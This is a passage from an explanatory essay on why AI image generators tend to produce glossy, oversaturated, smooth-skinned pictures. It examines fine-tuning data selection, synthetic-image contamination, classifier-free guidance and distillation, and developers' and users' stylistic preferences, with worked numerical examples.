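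Parts of their guidelines read like a description of the glossy look. The criteria included "vibrant colors and strong color contrast", dynamic lighting, depth between subject and background, and an uncluttered background. Unflattering angles counted against a picture. A photograph of the noodle scene, with its dirty dishes and harsh light, would have had little chance. But the criteria also included a high level of detail in the subject, which should work against waxy skin, and the rule of thirds, which usually means putting the subject off-centre.

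The fine-tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images each, so the model trained on each picture up to 480 times. Dai and colleagues then generated images from the same prompts with the pretrained and fine-tuned models. For each pair, they asked five annotators which image was more visually appealing, without showing them the prompt. On a standard set of 1,600 prompts, the annotators preferred the fine-tuned model 82.9% of the time and the pretrained one 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts modelled on real users' requests, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%.

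The pretrained model won 24.8% of comparisons against SDXL. It won 60.3% after fine-tuning on only 100 images, and 67.0% after fine-tuning on all 2,000. Dai and colleagues think the pretrained model could already make beautiful pictures, and that fine-tuning, which used no reward model or pairs of images, restricted it to making them.

The experiment shows how strongly a small set of photographs can change a generator's default style. It is less certain that the new style was glossy, because the researchers didn't measure colour, blur or texture before and after fine-tuning. They also used five times as much noise offset in fine-tuning as in the last stage of pretraining. Noise offset shifts the brightness of the training noise across the whole picture, which makes high-contrast images easier to generate. Some of the extra contrast may therefore come from the offset rather than from the 2,000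 photographs.

A later experiment suggests that the chosen images matter more than the method. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) selected 3,350 images for good colour balance and rich detail from a filtered pool of about 300 million, using a score they had calibrated on 1,000 hand-rated images. They fine-tuned five Stable Diffusion models on this set and, for comparison, on 3,350 images from LAION's 6.5+ subset.

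In side-by-side tests against the original models, annotators judged images from the versions fine-tuned on Alchemist more attractive 57% to 69% of the time and more complex 67% to 81% of the time. Complex, detailed images are in some ways the opposite of smooth ones, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't inevitably produce gloss, and a developer who fine-tunes on glossy images is choosing that look.

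Startsev and colleagues also tried a looser cut-off that admitted about 19,000 images. For all five models, annotators preferred the look of the images produced after training on the stricter set. A developer who keeps following results like these will end up with a very small, selective set, where a slight bias in the selection has the most effect.

### Pictures from other generators

Since 2022 the web has filled with generated images, and some developers blame these for the texture of newer models' output. The LongCat team writes that a small fraction of AI-generated images in the training data can make a model's images look "plastic" or "greasy". In its account, the model settles early on a narrow solution, which speeds up training at first but limits how realistic later fine-tuning can make the images. Krea also bans generated images from Krea 2's pretraining data.

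The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists three more models, Z-Image, FireRed-Image-Edit and Wan-Image, whose developers use a classifier to remove generated pictures. *LPM* (2026), a paper on a system for restoring video, justifies this filtering on the grounds that many generated pictures have overly smooth surfaces and too little fine random detail, which could bias a model toward synthetic texture.

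This testimony from people who train large models fits the waxy part of the glossy look well, but it isn't a controlled test. The LongCat team says its experiments indicate the effect, but doesn't say how many generated images it took or how plasticity was measured. A proper test would train one model on a set of photographs and another on the same set with a known share replaced by generated images, then compare the skin and fabric in their outputs. No such test seems to have been published, though several companies could run one. They may have filtered generated images out of their training data simply as an easy precaution.

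In practice, developers are also less strict about synthetic images than the warnings suggest. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining data that include synthetic sources. The LongCat team itself adds a small proportion of generated pictures of rare subjects in the middle of training, and hand-picked ones during supervised fine-tuning. It says their "strong stylistic consistency" helps the model converge quickly toward what people prefer, though a critic would say that this consistency narrows the model's range of styles.

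Contamination could explain why generators from different companies produce similar-looking images, since they may all have been trained on images from the same few popular products. But the first glossy generator must have become glossy for some other reason, so contamination can't explain where the look came from.

### When filtering is preference tuning

The training-data explanation overlaps with the preference-tuning explanation because both involve a score learned from people's judgements. Filtering uses such a score to select the generator's training pictures, while tuning against a reward model applies one to the generator's output.

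The mathematics is similar too. If a filter keeps the share $q$ of images that score at least $\tau$, the filtered data have the distribution

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/q & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

So a filter multiplies each picture's probability by either zero or $1/q$, while preference tuning multiplies it by a factor that varies smoothly with reward, $e^{r/\beta}$. Keeping the top tenth in the example above multiplied the odds of a glossy picture by about 4.1. Preference tuning on raters who favour gloss by 60:40 raises the odds by the same amount when $\beta$ is about 0.29.

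Startsev and colleagues didn't train on any reward, yet fine-tuning on the Alchemist images raised the ImageReward score for all five models. Fine-tuning on LAION's 6.5+ images raised it for four of the five. These gains may not reflect gloss, because ImageReward also measures how well a picture fits its prompt. But a company that truthfully says it never tunes on preferences could still have moved its model toward higher preference scores.

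The line disappears when the filtered pictures are a generator's own. Midjourney gives users four images per prompt and lets them enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a public training set, consists of images that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers keep retraining on such choices. Suppose users choose among $K$ images according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, and the next model trains only on the winners. As $K$ grows, the distribution after one round approaches

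$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

After $t$ rounds the original probabilities have been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to rescaling, which is exactly the optimum of preference tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.1$. With a 60:40 preference for vivid pictures, ten rounds raise their share from 30% to 96%, as in the earlier table, without anyone training a reward model. Choosing among only four images is slower, raising the share from 30% to about 37% in the first round instead of 39%.

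No company is known to train only on its own winners. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if real pictures stay in the training data, the average reward still rises but the model remains within a bounded distance of the best one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose taste changes as they get used to the output. Without outside data, whatever has an early advantage eventually takes over, but enough outside data makes the system settle at the same point wherever it started. Both results are theoretical, but they give developers a reason besides texture to keep training on real photographs.

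A filter can only select from existing pictures. It can fill a training set with the smoothest retouched skin on the web, but it can't add anything smoother. By contrast, a generator tuned to raise a preference score can keep producing more extreme pictures as long as the score rises. Fang and colleagues found that most generators exceed photographs in colour and contrast. Showing that filtering isn't enough to explain this would require comparing the generated pictures with the photographs that passed the filter.

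## The case that guidance and distillation produce it

Guidance can make a generator's colours more vivid than those in its training pictures, which filtering the training data can't do. Researchers can also change the guidance on a finished model, without altering its training data or tuning, and see how the colours change, so this explanation is easier to test than the others.

### Two estimates and an overshoot

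Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method as a way to trade variety for better individual pictures. During training, developers blank out some of the captions, often about 10%, so that the same network learns to estimate the noise with and without a prompt. When making a picture, the program computes both estimates at every step and combines them:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

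The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the program uses the prompted estimate as it stands, and above 1 it goes past that estimate. (Ho and Salimans use a weight equal to $s-1$, so their settings look one lower.)

Suppose a picture consists of a single number, its saturation. Without a prompt, saturation follows a normal distribution with mean 0.30. With the prompt the mean is 0.33 and the spread is the same. For a noisy value $x_t$, the best estimate of the noise then has the form $a x_t - b\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the noise level and the spread. Putting both estimates into the formula gives

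$$\epsilon = a x_t - b\,[\,0.30 + s\,(0.33-0.30)\,].$$

This is exactly the estimate a network would learn from pictures with a mean saturation of $0.30 + 0.03s$. At $s=5$ the mean is 0.45. If the standard deviation is 0.06, the average guided picture is more saturated than about 98% of the pictures that fit the prompt. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how guidance can turn a small difference between prompted and unprompted pictures into a large one.

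### Why strong guidance oversaturates

While building Imagen, an early image generator, Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google found that stronger guidance made pictures fit their prompts better but also made them highly saturated and unnatural (*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, 2022). Their training pictures had pixel values between −1 and 1, and strong guidance pushed the estimate of the finished picture outside that range. The network then had to work from an input unlike anything in its training.

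Saharia and colleagues first tried clipping out-of-range pixel values to the nearest limit. This prevented blank images, but very strong guidance still produced oversaturated pictures with less detail. Their second method, dynamic thresholding, takes a high percentile of the absolute pixel values, clips all values to that magnitude, and divides them by it. They reported significantly better photorealism with this method. Suppose the percentile is 1.6 and two neighbouring pixels have values of 1.2 and 1.6. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.75 and 1, while simple clipping turns both into 1. The loss of such differences under simple clipping suggests one way that guidance could smooth skin, at least in the highlights.

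A later explanation doesn't depend on pixel limits. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, converted the noise estimates into estimates of the finished picture, $D_{\text{cond}}$ and $D_{\text{uncond}}$. The guidance formula becomes

$$D = D_{\text{cond}} + (s-1)\,(D_{\text{cond}} - D_{\text{uncond}}).$$

They split the difference in brackets into a part parallel to $D_{\text{cond}}$ and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies the picture by a number above 1, much like turning up the contrast on a screen. If that part is 2% of the size of $D_{\text{cond}}$, then $s=5$ multiplies the picture by 1.08 in one step. In their example images, the parallel part alone added saturation and barely changed the quality, while the perpendicular part alone improved quality without oversaturating.

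Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each update and pushes against the direction of earlier updates. On SDXL at $s=15$, it lowered average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. Precision, a measure of the quality of individual pictures, rose slightly. But the parallel part doesn't seem to cause all of the excess saturation. On another model, EDM2, ordinary guidance gave a saturation of 0.46 and APG gave 0.33. When Sadat and colleagues kept the other two changes but didn't shrink the parallel part separately, saturation was still only 0.37.

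Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, traced oversaturation to a picture's low frequencies, which are its broad shapes and gradual changes of colour. Pictures generated without the high frequencies lost fine detail but were still oversaturated. Within the low frequencies, the excess came from areas where the estimate hardly changed between steps. A push of +0.1 at every step accumulates in these areas, whereas pushes of +0.3 and −0.2 partly cancel elsewhere. Song and Lai halved the weight of the slow-changing areas, which lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's saturation from 0.44 to 0.36 at $s=10$.

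They also measured four models under ordinary guidance, using captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs:

| Model | No prompt | $s=5$ | $s=10$ | $s=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| SDXL | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Saturation rises with guidance from $s=5$ in every row, but the first two rows don't fit the one-number example. There, saturation moves in a straight line as $s$ grows, so it can't start at 0.37, fall to 0.32 and then climb to 0.39. The contrast effect that Sadat and colleagues describe fits better because it doesn't require the prompted pictures to be more colourful to begin with. Early in sampling, the unprompted estimate is probably close to a grey average of everything, while the prompted one already has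 definite colours. The difference between them then looks like a faint copy of the prompted picture, and adding more of it strengthens whatever colours are there. (The unprompted pictures from the two older models were poor, so their saturation may not mean much.)

It is less clear how much excess colour this explains at ordinary settings. At $s=5$ the four models average between 0.31 and 0.39, close to the 0.33 that Fang and colleagues give for real photographs. Yet Fang and colleagues found a gap of 0.15 between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and real photographs, which they cut to 0.07 by varying guidance across the image, without retraining. The prompts and settings evidently make a large difference.

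### Fixing the exaggeration in the weights

Ordinary guidance runs the network twice per step. Guidance distillation removes one of those runs by training a student model to reproduce the combined estimate directly. The student minimises the average of

$$\big\|\,\epsilon_{\text{student}}(x_t, c, s) - [\,\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\,]\,\big\|^2.$$

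The training procedure in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) picks $s$ at random from a range, so the student learns to imitate the teacher at many guidance strengths. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, proves that a student that exactly matches its guided teacher follows the same path from noise to picture. In the one-number example, such a student would make pictures with a mean saturation of 0.45 without any guidance step, exaggerating saturation exactly as much as the teacher does.

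Some distilled models, such as FLUX.1 Krea, still let the user adjust the guidance strength. Black Forest Labs' example code for that model sets the guidance scale to 4.5. Others are harder to adjust. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell as having the guidance "baked in" to the prompted estimate. It reports that in heavily distilled models, the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates points in a markedly different direction than in the original model. Subtracting that difference would therefore probably not restore the original colours.

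Since it largely avoids the gloss, FLUX.1 Krea is also a counterexample to the stronger claim that guidance distillation makes a model glossy.

Few-step distillation reduces the number of sampling steps. In one common version, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then becomes the teacher for the next student. *AssetGen* (2026), which describes a system for making 3D objects, used this method to cut its texture generator from 32 steps to 4. It then distilled the guidance as well, and needed an extra training term that matched colour statistics to reduce colour drift. That term didn't improve pixel accuracy, so a team measuring only pixel accuracy might have left it out.

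In theory, few-step models should tend to smooth texture. A student that can't predict where a pore should go minimises squared error by averaging the possibilities, which produces smooth skin. However, if the teacher's steps involve no randomness, the noisy input determines the answer, and a large enough student doesn't need to average. The available evidence points to excess colour rather than lost texture. *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026) reports that one popular method transfers fine detail well but often oversaturates, and that the oversaturation grows over the length of a video. Skin in still photographs might behave differently, and there seem to be no measurements of it before and after distillation.

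### Waxy detail and the autoencoder

Most generators add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image. The encoder of an autoencoder shrinks the picture, and the decoder expands the result. The original Stable Diffusion reduced a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a ratio of 48 to 1. Some detail is lost at that ratio, and pores and fabric weave are obvious candidates. The decoder can generate plausible replacements or leave the surface smooth.

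If the autoencoder causes waxy skin, passing a real photograph through the encoder and decoder, without the generator, should make the skin waxy. Anyone with an open model can run this test. If the pores survive, the generator must be leaving them out.

The two FLUX models offer a rough comparison. Black Forest Labs calls FLUX.1 Krea a "drop-in replacement" for FLUX.1 [dev], so they presumably share an autoencoder. Krea used fine-tuning and preference tuning to reduce the plastic texture that Sangwu Lee had complained of. A shared autoencoder may limit the finest detail in both models, but it can't explain the difference between them.

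Oversaturation can occur without an autoencoder, since Imagen worked directly on pixels and still produced oversaturated images. Song and Lai's experiment also makes it harder to blame one mechanism for both oversaturation and smooth skin. The excess colour is in the broad areas of the picture, whereas skin texture is fine detail, so a model can produce both vivid colours and visible pores.

### Faces and backgrounds

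Guidance also affects what a picture contains. Ho and Salimans relate it to choosing pictures with probability proportional to

$$p(x\mid c)\;p(c\mid x)^{s-1},$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that someone who saw picture $x$ would guess prompt $c$. This has the same form as preference tuning, with $\log p(c\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(s-1)$, so $s=5$ corresponds to $\beta=0.25$. The match is only approximate, because a real network's estimates needn't correspond to any consistent set of probabilities. Still, it suggests which traits guidance will exaggerate.

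Suppose 20% of all pictures have a blurred background, but 40% of portraits do. By this formula, guidance at $s=5$ raises the share among generated portraits to 97%. If blur were equally common with and without the prompt, guidance wouldn't change its share. If only 10% of pictures of people eating in messy kitchens had a blurred background, guidance would cut that to less than 1%.

So guidance should make a tired office worker look very tired and a messy kitchen look filthy. The noodle pictures looked more like advertisements than like caricatures of this kind. Guidance could still produce the advertising look if a prompt rewriter added "portrait lens" or "soft bokeh", because guidance would then exaggerate the blur. Similarly, guidance favours good-looking faces only if they go with the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) offers a more direct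 explanation for them, a bias toward attractive faces in preference data and reward models.

The centred subject is easier to attribute to guidance. A picture with one large, clear subject and little else is easy to match to its prompt, and Sadat and colleagues note that high guidance tends to simplify compositions.

### Choosing the guidance scale

People usually choose $s$ by looking at results. *Joker* (2024), which describes a system for making 3D heads, reports that values around 5 gave blurry heads and values around 30 gave oversaturated ones, and settles on 19. The system uses guidance differently from an ordinary image generator, so these numbers don't carry over.

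The best guidance weight depends on what the developer measures. FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, is often best with weak guidance. Saharia and colleagues used a weight of 1.35 in Imagen's first stage for their FID result, though they used 8 in the stage that enlarged the picture. One few-step model in *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) had its best FID at a weight of about 2.

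Reward model scores can rise even as stronger guidance degrades a picture. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that the HPSv2 score for an SDXL picture of an astronaut riding a horse rose from 31.45 at $s=5.5$ to 32.60 at $s=20$, even though the picture had started to deteriorate. On 100 prompts, ImageReward scores also rose with guidance over this range. Some of the rise may be justified, since stronger guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better.

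This is a possible mechanism behind Krea's complaint about benchmarks. SDXL scored 55.8% on GenEval at a guidance scale of $s=5.5$ and 59.6% at about 14, but only 56.5% at about 16. Even so, a developer who raised guidance to get the objects right could make the colours more vivid without meaning to.

The same experiments compared APG, the less saturated method, with ordinary guidance at 5.5. HPSv2 scored APG's picture higher for only 18% to 22% of prompts, depending on the prompt set, while LAION's aesthetic predictor scored it higher for 46% to 56%. These automated scores don't measure what people would have chosen, but they suggest why a company might pass over a remedy that adds almost no computing time. Sadat and colleagues timed the whole guidance calculation at 0.45 milliseconds, compared with 130 milliseconds for one run of SDXL's network.

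Preference can therefore enter a product through the guidance scale even if nobody tunes the model on preferences. A team might show raters the same prompts at $s=3$, 5 and 8 and release the setting they prefer. If a model has had both guidance and preference tuning, you can't tell from the finished pictures which one added the colour, though Krea at least ran the reinforcement learning for Krea 2 without guidance. Because the scale is a single number, raters can only use it to choose a stronger or weaker version of what the prompt implies. They can't use it to ask for younger faces in every picture.

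## The case that users like it and developers chose it

Developers choose the guidance scale, the fine-tuning images and the default settings. On one view, these choices fully explain the glossy look, because customers like glossy pictures and companies knowingly supply them. Several developers have supported this view by publicly describing how they wanted their pictures to look.

### Vivid and natural

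OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, a November 2023 guide for programmers, introduced a style setting with two values. "Vivid" made DALL-E 3 lean toward hyper-real and dramatic images, while "natural" produced images closer to what the guide called the blander realism of DALL-E 2. Vivid was the default, and ChatGPT used it for every DALL-E 3 image, so its users did not choose the setting.

The author tried both on a prompt for a professional photoshoot of a Chemex coffee brewer. The author thought the vivid version looked great but "might pop too much" for some purposes, such as logos and stock photos, and recommended natural for those. Critics often compare the glossy look to stock photography, but the author apparently found vivid too strong for stock photos.

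The shape of the picture also changed its look. With the same coffee prompt, wide pictures were professional-looking close-ups with blurred backgrounds, while tall ones looked like candid phone snapshots. The model probably learned this association from its training data, where phone snapshots are likely common among tall photographs. It's unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose it.

The setting works only with DALL-E 3, according to OpenAI's programming documentation page *Class ImageGenerateParams.Style*. Anyone using a later OpenAI model has to ask for a plainer look in the prompt, and TechRadar's reviewer found that this doesn't always work with ChatGPT Images 2.5.

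### Midjourney's house style

Midjourney had a deliberate style from early on, though at first it looked nothing like an advertisement. 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder Talked about Its Art Style, Copyright & What AI Is* reports that in 2022 Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he definitely didn't want the pictures to look like photos, and described them as whimsical, abstract and weird. In the original interview, The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’*, Holz explained that a photograph of a dog would be a boring response to the prompt "dog", since Google's image search already supplies those.

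He had a point about short prompts. Every picture has lighting, colours and an arrangement, and the word "dog" specifies none of them, so a developer can't leave style out. The developer can either give everyone a flattering style or give each person a random draw from the training data, where many pictures of dogs are badly lit.

By version 6, the default for several months of 2024, Midjourney's descriptions of its product had come closer to describing the glossy look. The company wrote in *Stylize*, a help page from that period, that it had trained its product to "favor artistic color, composition, and forms". The stylize setting controlled how strongly that training applied. *Style*, another page from the same period, described a raw mode with "less automatic beautification". Midjourney presumably intended the effect, since it called its own processing beautification.

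Midjourney has also twice released a plainer model and then returned to a more stylized one. The programmer Simon Willison used version 5 to generate photorealistic pelicans having tea outdoors. *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023) quotes the company's claim that the next version was "more opinionated (like V4)" and much easier to use with short prompts. Midjourney made that version the default about a day after releasing it.

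Something similar happened in March 2026, when Midjourney released an early version 8 and acknowledged in *V8 Alpha* that it was still working on the default look. Geeky Gadgets reports that some users found the results flat or too literal. The following month, Midjourney's *V8.1 Alpha* promised a familiar look "in the spirit of V7". If users had been tired of the house style, a flatter model should have pleased them. But the complaints are second-hand, version 8 was unfinished, and people who test early versions of Midjourney tend to like it already.

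Midjourney's current version, 8.2, became the default on July 24, 2026, according to *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). In *Version 8.2*, the company says the new version's images should be more "creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", which doesn't sound like stock photography. Users still have the Stylize and Raw mode controls. Stylize runs from 0 to 1,000 with a default of 100, and Midjourney now describes low values as literal and high ones as artistic. Raw mode turns off what Midjourney's *Raw* help page calls the "auto-pilot", and with simple prompts it often gives more realistic, photo-like pictures. So the company adds at least some of what makes Midjourney's images look unlike photographs, and users can remove that part. The help page doesn't explain whether the auto-pilot is a separately tuned model, a rewritten prompt or something else.

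### The community's taste and one user's

Midjourney attributes the added style to its users. Its announcement of personalization, *Personalization (--p)*, explains that its algorithms fill in whatever a prompt leaves unspoken with preferences that are "really the combined biases and preferences of our community". Holz had already told The Verge in 2022 that a recent update made everything look much better because the company had trained on what people liked making, without adding any paintings.

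Midjourney's personalization replaces the community's taste with the individual user's, learned from likes and from choices between pairs of images. It required roughly 200 ratings at first. Midjourney later cut the minimum to 40 and said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200.

These numbers are about right for a mild taste. If a user picks the more vivid of two pictures 60% of the time, the share observed after $n$ choices has a standard error of

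$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}.$$

That is 7.7 percentage points with 40 choices, so this user could easily look indifferent. It is 3.5 points with 200 choices, and their taste is fairly clear. A well-designed system should stay near the community average until it has enough ratings to justify leaving it, so light users mostly get the community's taste. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature* reports that the feature won't make much difference for most people, particularly if they use Midjourney only occasionally.

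Personalization has since become harder to avoid. According to Midjourney's *Version*, people had to unlock a personalization profile before they could use version 8.1. That makes it riskier to explain recent Midjourney pictures by an average taste. It also gives Midjourney the best evidence on whether its users want the default style. Midjourney could count how many profiles push pictures toward that style and how many push them away from it, but it doesn't seem to have published such a count.

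### Playground's complaint about dull colours

In 2024, Playground, whose image generator had hundreds of thousands of users, thought other models' pictures weren't colourful enough and made vivid colour and contrast an explicit goal of its new model (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024, *Playground v2.5*).

Developers who chose the glossy look were partly fixing a real defect in SDXL, which couldn't produce a pure black or pure white picture and struggled to put a subject on a plain background. Following earlier researchers, Li and colleagues blame the way SDXL's developers added noise in training, which left a faint trace of the original picture in even the noisiest training mixture.

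To see why this matters, suppose that the noisiest mixture is 95% noise and 5% picture. An individual pixel gives almost nothing away, but the noise averages out over the whole image. In a greyscale picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with black as −1 and white as 1, the average of the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.95}{\sqrt{128 \times 128}} \approx 0.0074.$$

A black picture shifts the average by −0.05, almost seven standard deviations, so the network learns to infer overall brightness from the noisiest mixture. When it generates a picture, it starts from pure noise, which averages close to 0, and it treats that average as a sign of medium brightness. This makes very dark and very light pictures hard to generate.

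Developers had been using noise offset, as Meta did for Emu, to help models make black backgrounds. Playground instead trained a model from scratch with a different noise schedule, EDM, in which the last step is almost pure noise. Being able to make a black background brings a model closer to photography, so some of the contrast that people now complain about began as a fix for a real flaw.

Playground wanted more than a repair, so it fine-tuned the model on pictures selected through user ratings. It chose among candidate sets by looking at grids of the results. For images of people, one of its four priorities was "Overall lighting, color, saturation, and depth-of-field". Li and colleagues say they took these priorities from usage patterns and user feedback.

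They also compared their model's pictures with 30,000 made with Midjourney 5.2, which they had filtered with an aesthetic score. During training they made sure that the FID between the two sets was falling, meaning that their model's pictures were coming to resemble a competitor's. Checks like this can make products from different companies look alike even without a shared taste or flaw.

Playground's other priorities for people were facial detail, gaze and hair texture, which are more or less the opposite of waxy skin. Midjourney likewise credits its version 7 with richer textures. The three companies' stated aims include colour, drama, beauty and sometimes background blur, but not smoothness, so developers seem to have chosen at most part of the glossy look.

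### An accident that stayed

Some critics think DALL-E 3's style was unintended. They argue that a training step that improved something else, such as how well pictures followed prompts, also made the pictures tacky, and that nobody at the company knew or cared enough about art to block it. The order of events is consistent with this, since DALL-E 2 had little style of its own and DALL-E 3 both followed prompts better and looked more garish.

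OpenAI's style setting rules out the strongest version of this, because the company had noticed the look, named it and made it the default. A weaker version is still possible, in which the look arrived by accident, people at OpenAI liked it, and the company added a plainer setting for customers who didn't. The guide recommended the "natural" setting for cases where DALL-E 3 "over-exaggerates" a subject, which suggests that the effect was not entirely planned.

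Midjourney's style was deliberate, but it had accidental features too. Its early model tended to produce blues and oranges, and repeatedly generated one woman whom users called Miss Journey. Holz told The Verge that the team didn't know where she came from and was trying to break up the repeated faces. He said that whenever the company tried something new, it generated a thousand images and looked at them. He also said the pictures should be "generally beautiful", but that there wasn't really an intention behind the style.

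Choosing this way is preference tuning by hand, with the staff as raters, and it is closer to selection than to design. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model for various technical reasons and releases the one whose thousand sample pictures look best. No one has asked for more contrast, but if the versions differ in contrast and the team likes it, the released model will have more. After a few years of such releases, the product will have a strong style that nobody deliberately chose.

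Whether tuning went too far depends more on what users want than on what developers intended, so deciding it takes evidence about users. A developer can deliberately aim for vivid colour and still produce more than users want, or arrive by accident at exactly the amount they want.

### What a 4.8-fold preference means

Li and colleagues tested Playground v2.5 on Playground's own users. Users saw a prompt and two pictures from different models, without knowing which model had made which, and picked the one they found more aesthetically pleasing. At least seven people judged each pair, and a model won only if it led by two or more votes. On prompts written by real users, people favoured v2.5 over SDXL by a factor of 4.8, compared with 2.5 for the previous Playground model in a similar test. Playground v2.5 also beat DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2.

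These ratios sound like overwhelming preferences, but the voting rule magnifies small ones. With exactly seven voters, a two-vote lead means at least 5 to 2. If each voter independently picks the new model with probability $p$, and the same $p$ applies to every pair, the results look like this:

| Chance that one voter picks the new model | Pairs won | Pairs tied | Pairs lost | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
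| 50% | 23% | 55% | 23% | 1.0 |
| 56% | 34% | 52% | 14% | 2.4 |
| 61% | 44% | 47% | 9% | 5.1 |
| 70% | 65% | 32% | 3% | 22.5 |

If the reported 4.8 is the number of wins per loss, individual voters may have picked v2.5 only about 61% of the time. The real share would be higher if voters nearly all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on others. Still, a company could truthfully advertise a 4.8-fold preference even if nearly four in ten votes went against v2.5. Under the usual goal of preference tuning, a preference of about that strength for vivid pictures is enough to make a model produce them almost every time.

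The test also doesn't isolate the effect of gloss. Playground v2.5 drew better faces and hands than SDXL and handled wide and tall pictures better, and any of these improvements could have won votes. Several of the sample prompts that Li and colleagues print also ask for a studio photo, sharp focus or "perfect lighting", and a glossy picture is a correct response to those requests.

Those prompts are some evidence that users like gloss, because people took the trouble to ask for it. They may also be a habit. Users copy one another's prompts, and someone who adds "studio photo, intricate details" may be hoping for fewer mistakes without particularly wanting studio lighting.

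### More colourful than natural

A cleaner experiment would change only the colour, as Elena Fedorovskaya, Huib de Ridder and Frans Blommaert did with photographs of natural scenes in a 1997 study. They strengthened or weakened the colours and had people judge the results for both quality and naturalness. Pictures judged more natural were mostly judged better in quality too, but people preferred pictures somewhat more colourful than the ones they found most natural.

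"Oversaturated" can mean more saturated than looks natural or more saturated than people like, so people can prefer a picture that is oversaturated in the first sense. Suppose a photograph looks most natural at its original saturation, but people like it most at 10% above that. At 105% of the original saturation, it looks slightly less natural and people like it slightly more. At 150%, it looks less natural and people like it less than the original.

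Many generated pictures probably lie beyond that band. Fang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures were about 45% more saturated than real photographs. The two studies measured colour differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a mild taste for extra colour could justify a small increase in saturation, but probably not one that large.

The 1997 photograph experiment suggests that a liking for extra colour is an ordinary human taste that image companies inherited, since it involved no prompts or rival companies and no participant could have suspected that a picture was AI-generated. It doesn't show whether people also like waxy skin or centred subjects, which would take similar experiments to test.

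### One picture or a whole feed

All of this evidence comes from people judging one or two pictures at a time. Linus Lee's objection, that people might not want a world full of the pictures they pick, therefore applies to the colour experiments as much as to Playground's votes.

Let $v$ be the share of vivid pictures in a feed, and suppose that vivid pictures lose their appeal as they become common. The advantage of a vivid picture over a muted one might then be

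$$a(v) = 0.4 - 0.8v.$$

In a feed of muted pictures, a vivid one has an advantage of 0.4, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into about 60% of the votes. Once half the feed is vivid the advantage is gone. When everything is vivid, 60% of people would choose the muted picture. Counting a muted picture as zero, the average value of a picture in the feed is

$$v\,a(v) = 0.4v - 0.8v^2.$$

This is highest at $v=0.25$, so viewers would be best off with a quarter of the pictures vivid. It falls back to zero at $v=0.5$ and to −0.4 at $v=1$. But anyone posting a picture gains by making it vivid until the share reaches a half, so the share rises past what is best for viewers. A developer that recruits fresh raters for every test and always compares its pictures with a plain baseline will keep measuring an advantage of 0.4 and may go all the way to $v=1$, leaving viewers even worse off.

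The numbers are invented, but researchers could easily test the assumption behind them. They could show one group twenty vivid pictures and another twenty muted ones, then ask both groups to choose between the same pairs. If the objection is right, the first group should choose the vivid picture less often. A company could run a better test by giving random groups of customers different defaults for two months and counting how many pictures each group kept and deleted, and how many people changed the setting.

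Defenders of the users' taste have a partial reply. Playground ran its test inside its product, with people who were there to generate images, and many of them must have seen a great deal of AI output already. They still preferred the model with stronger colour. If exposure wore the preference out within a few dozen pictures, it should have been weak in this group to begin with. (It may have been, since nobody compared them with newcomers.)

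Midjourney also collects more than quick choices between two pictures. Its users can like or dislike their own generated images, which they asked for and perhaps planned to use. The company says in *V8.1 Updates* that users' ratings are helping it improve version 8.2. For personalization, it has replaced pairwise comparisons with a list of images that users scroll through and click, which is more like looking at a feed. It expects this method to be faster and more accurate. But people still respond to single pictures, and those who rate images are probably the most enthusiastic customers.

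### Clicks and suspicion

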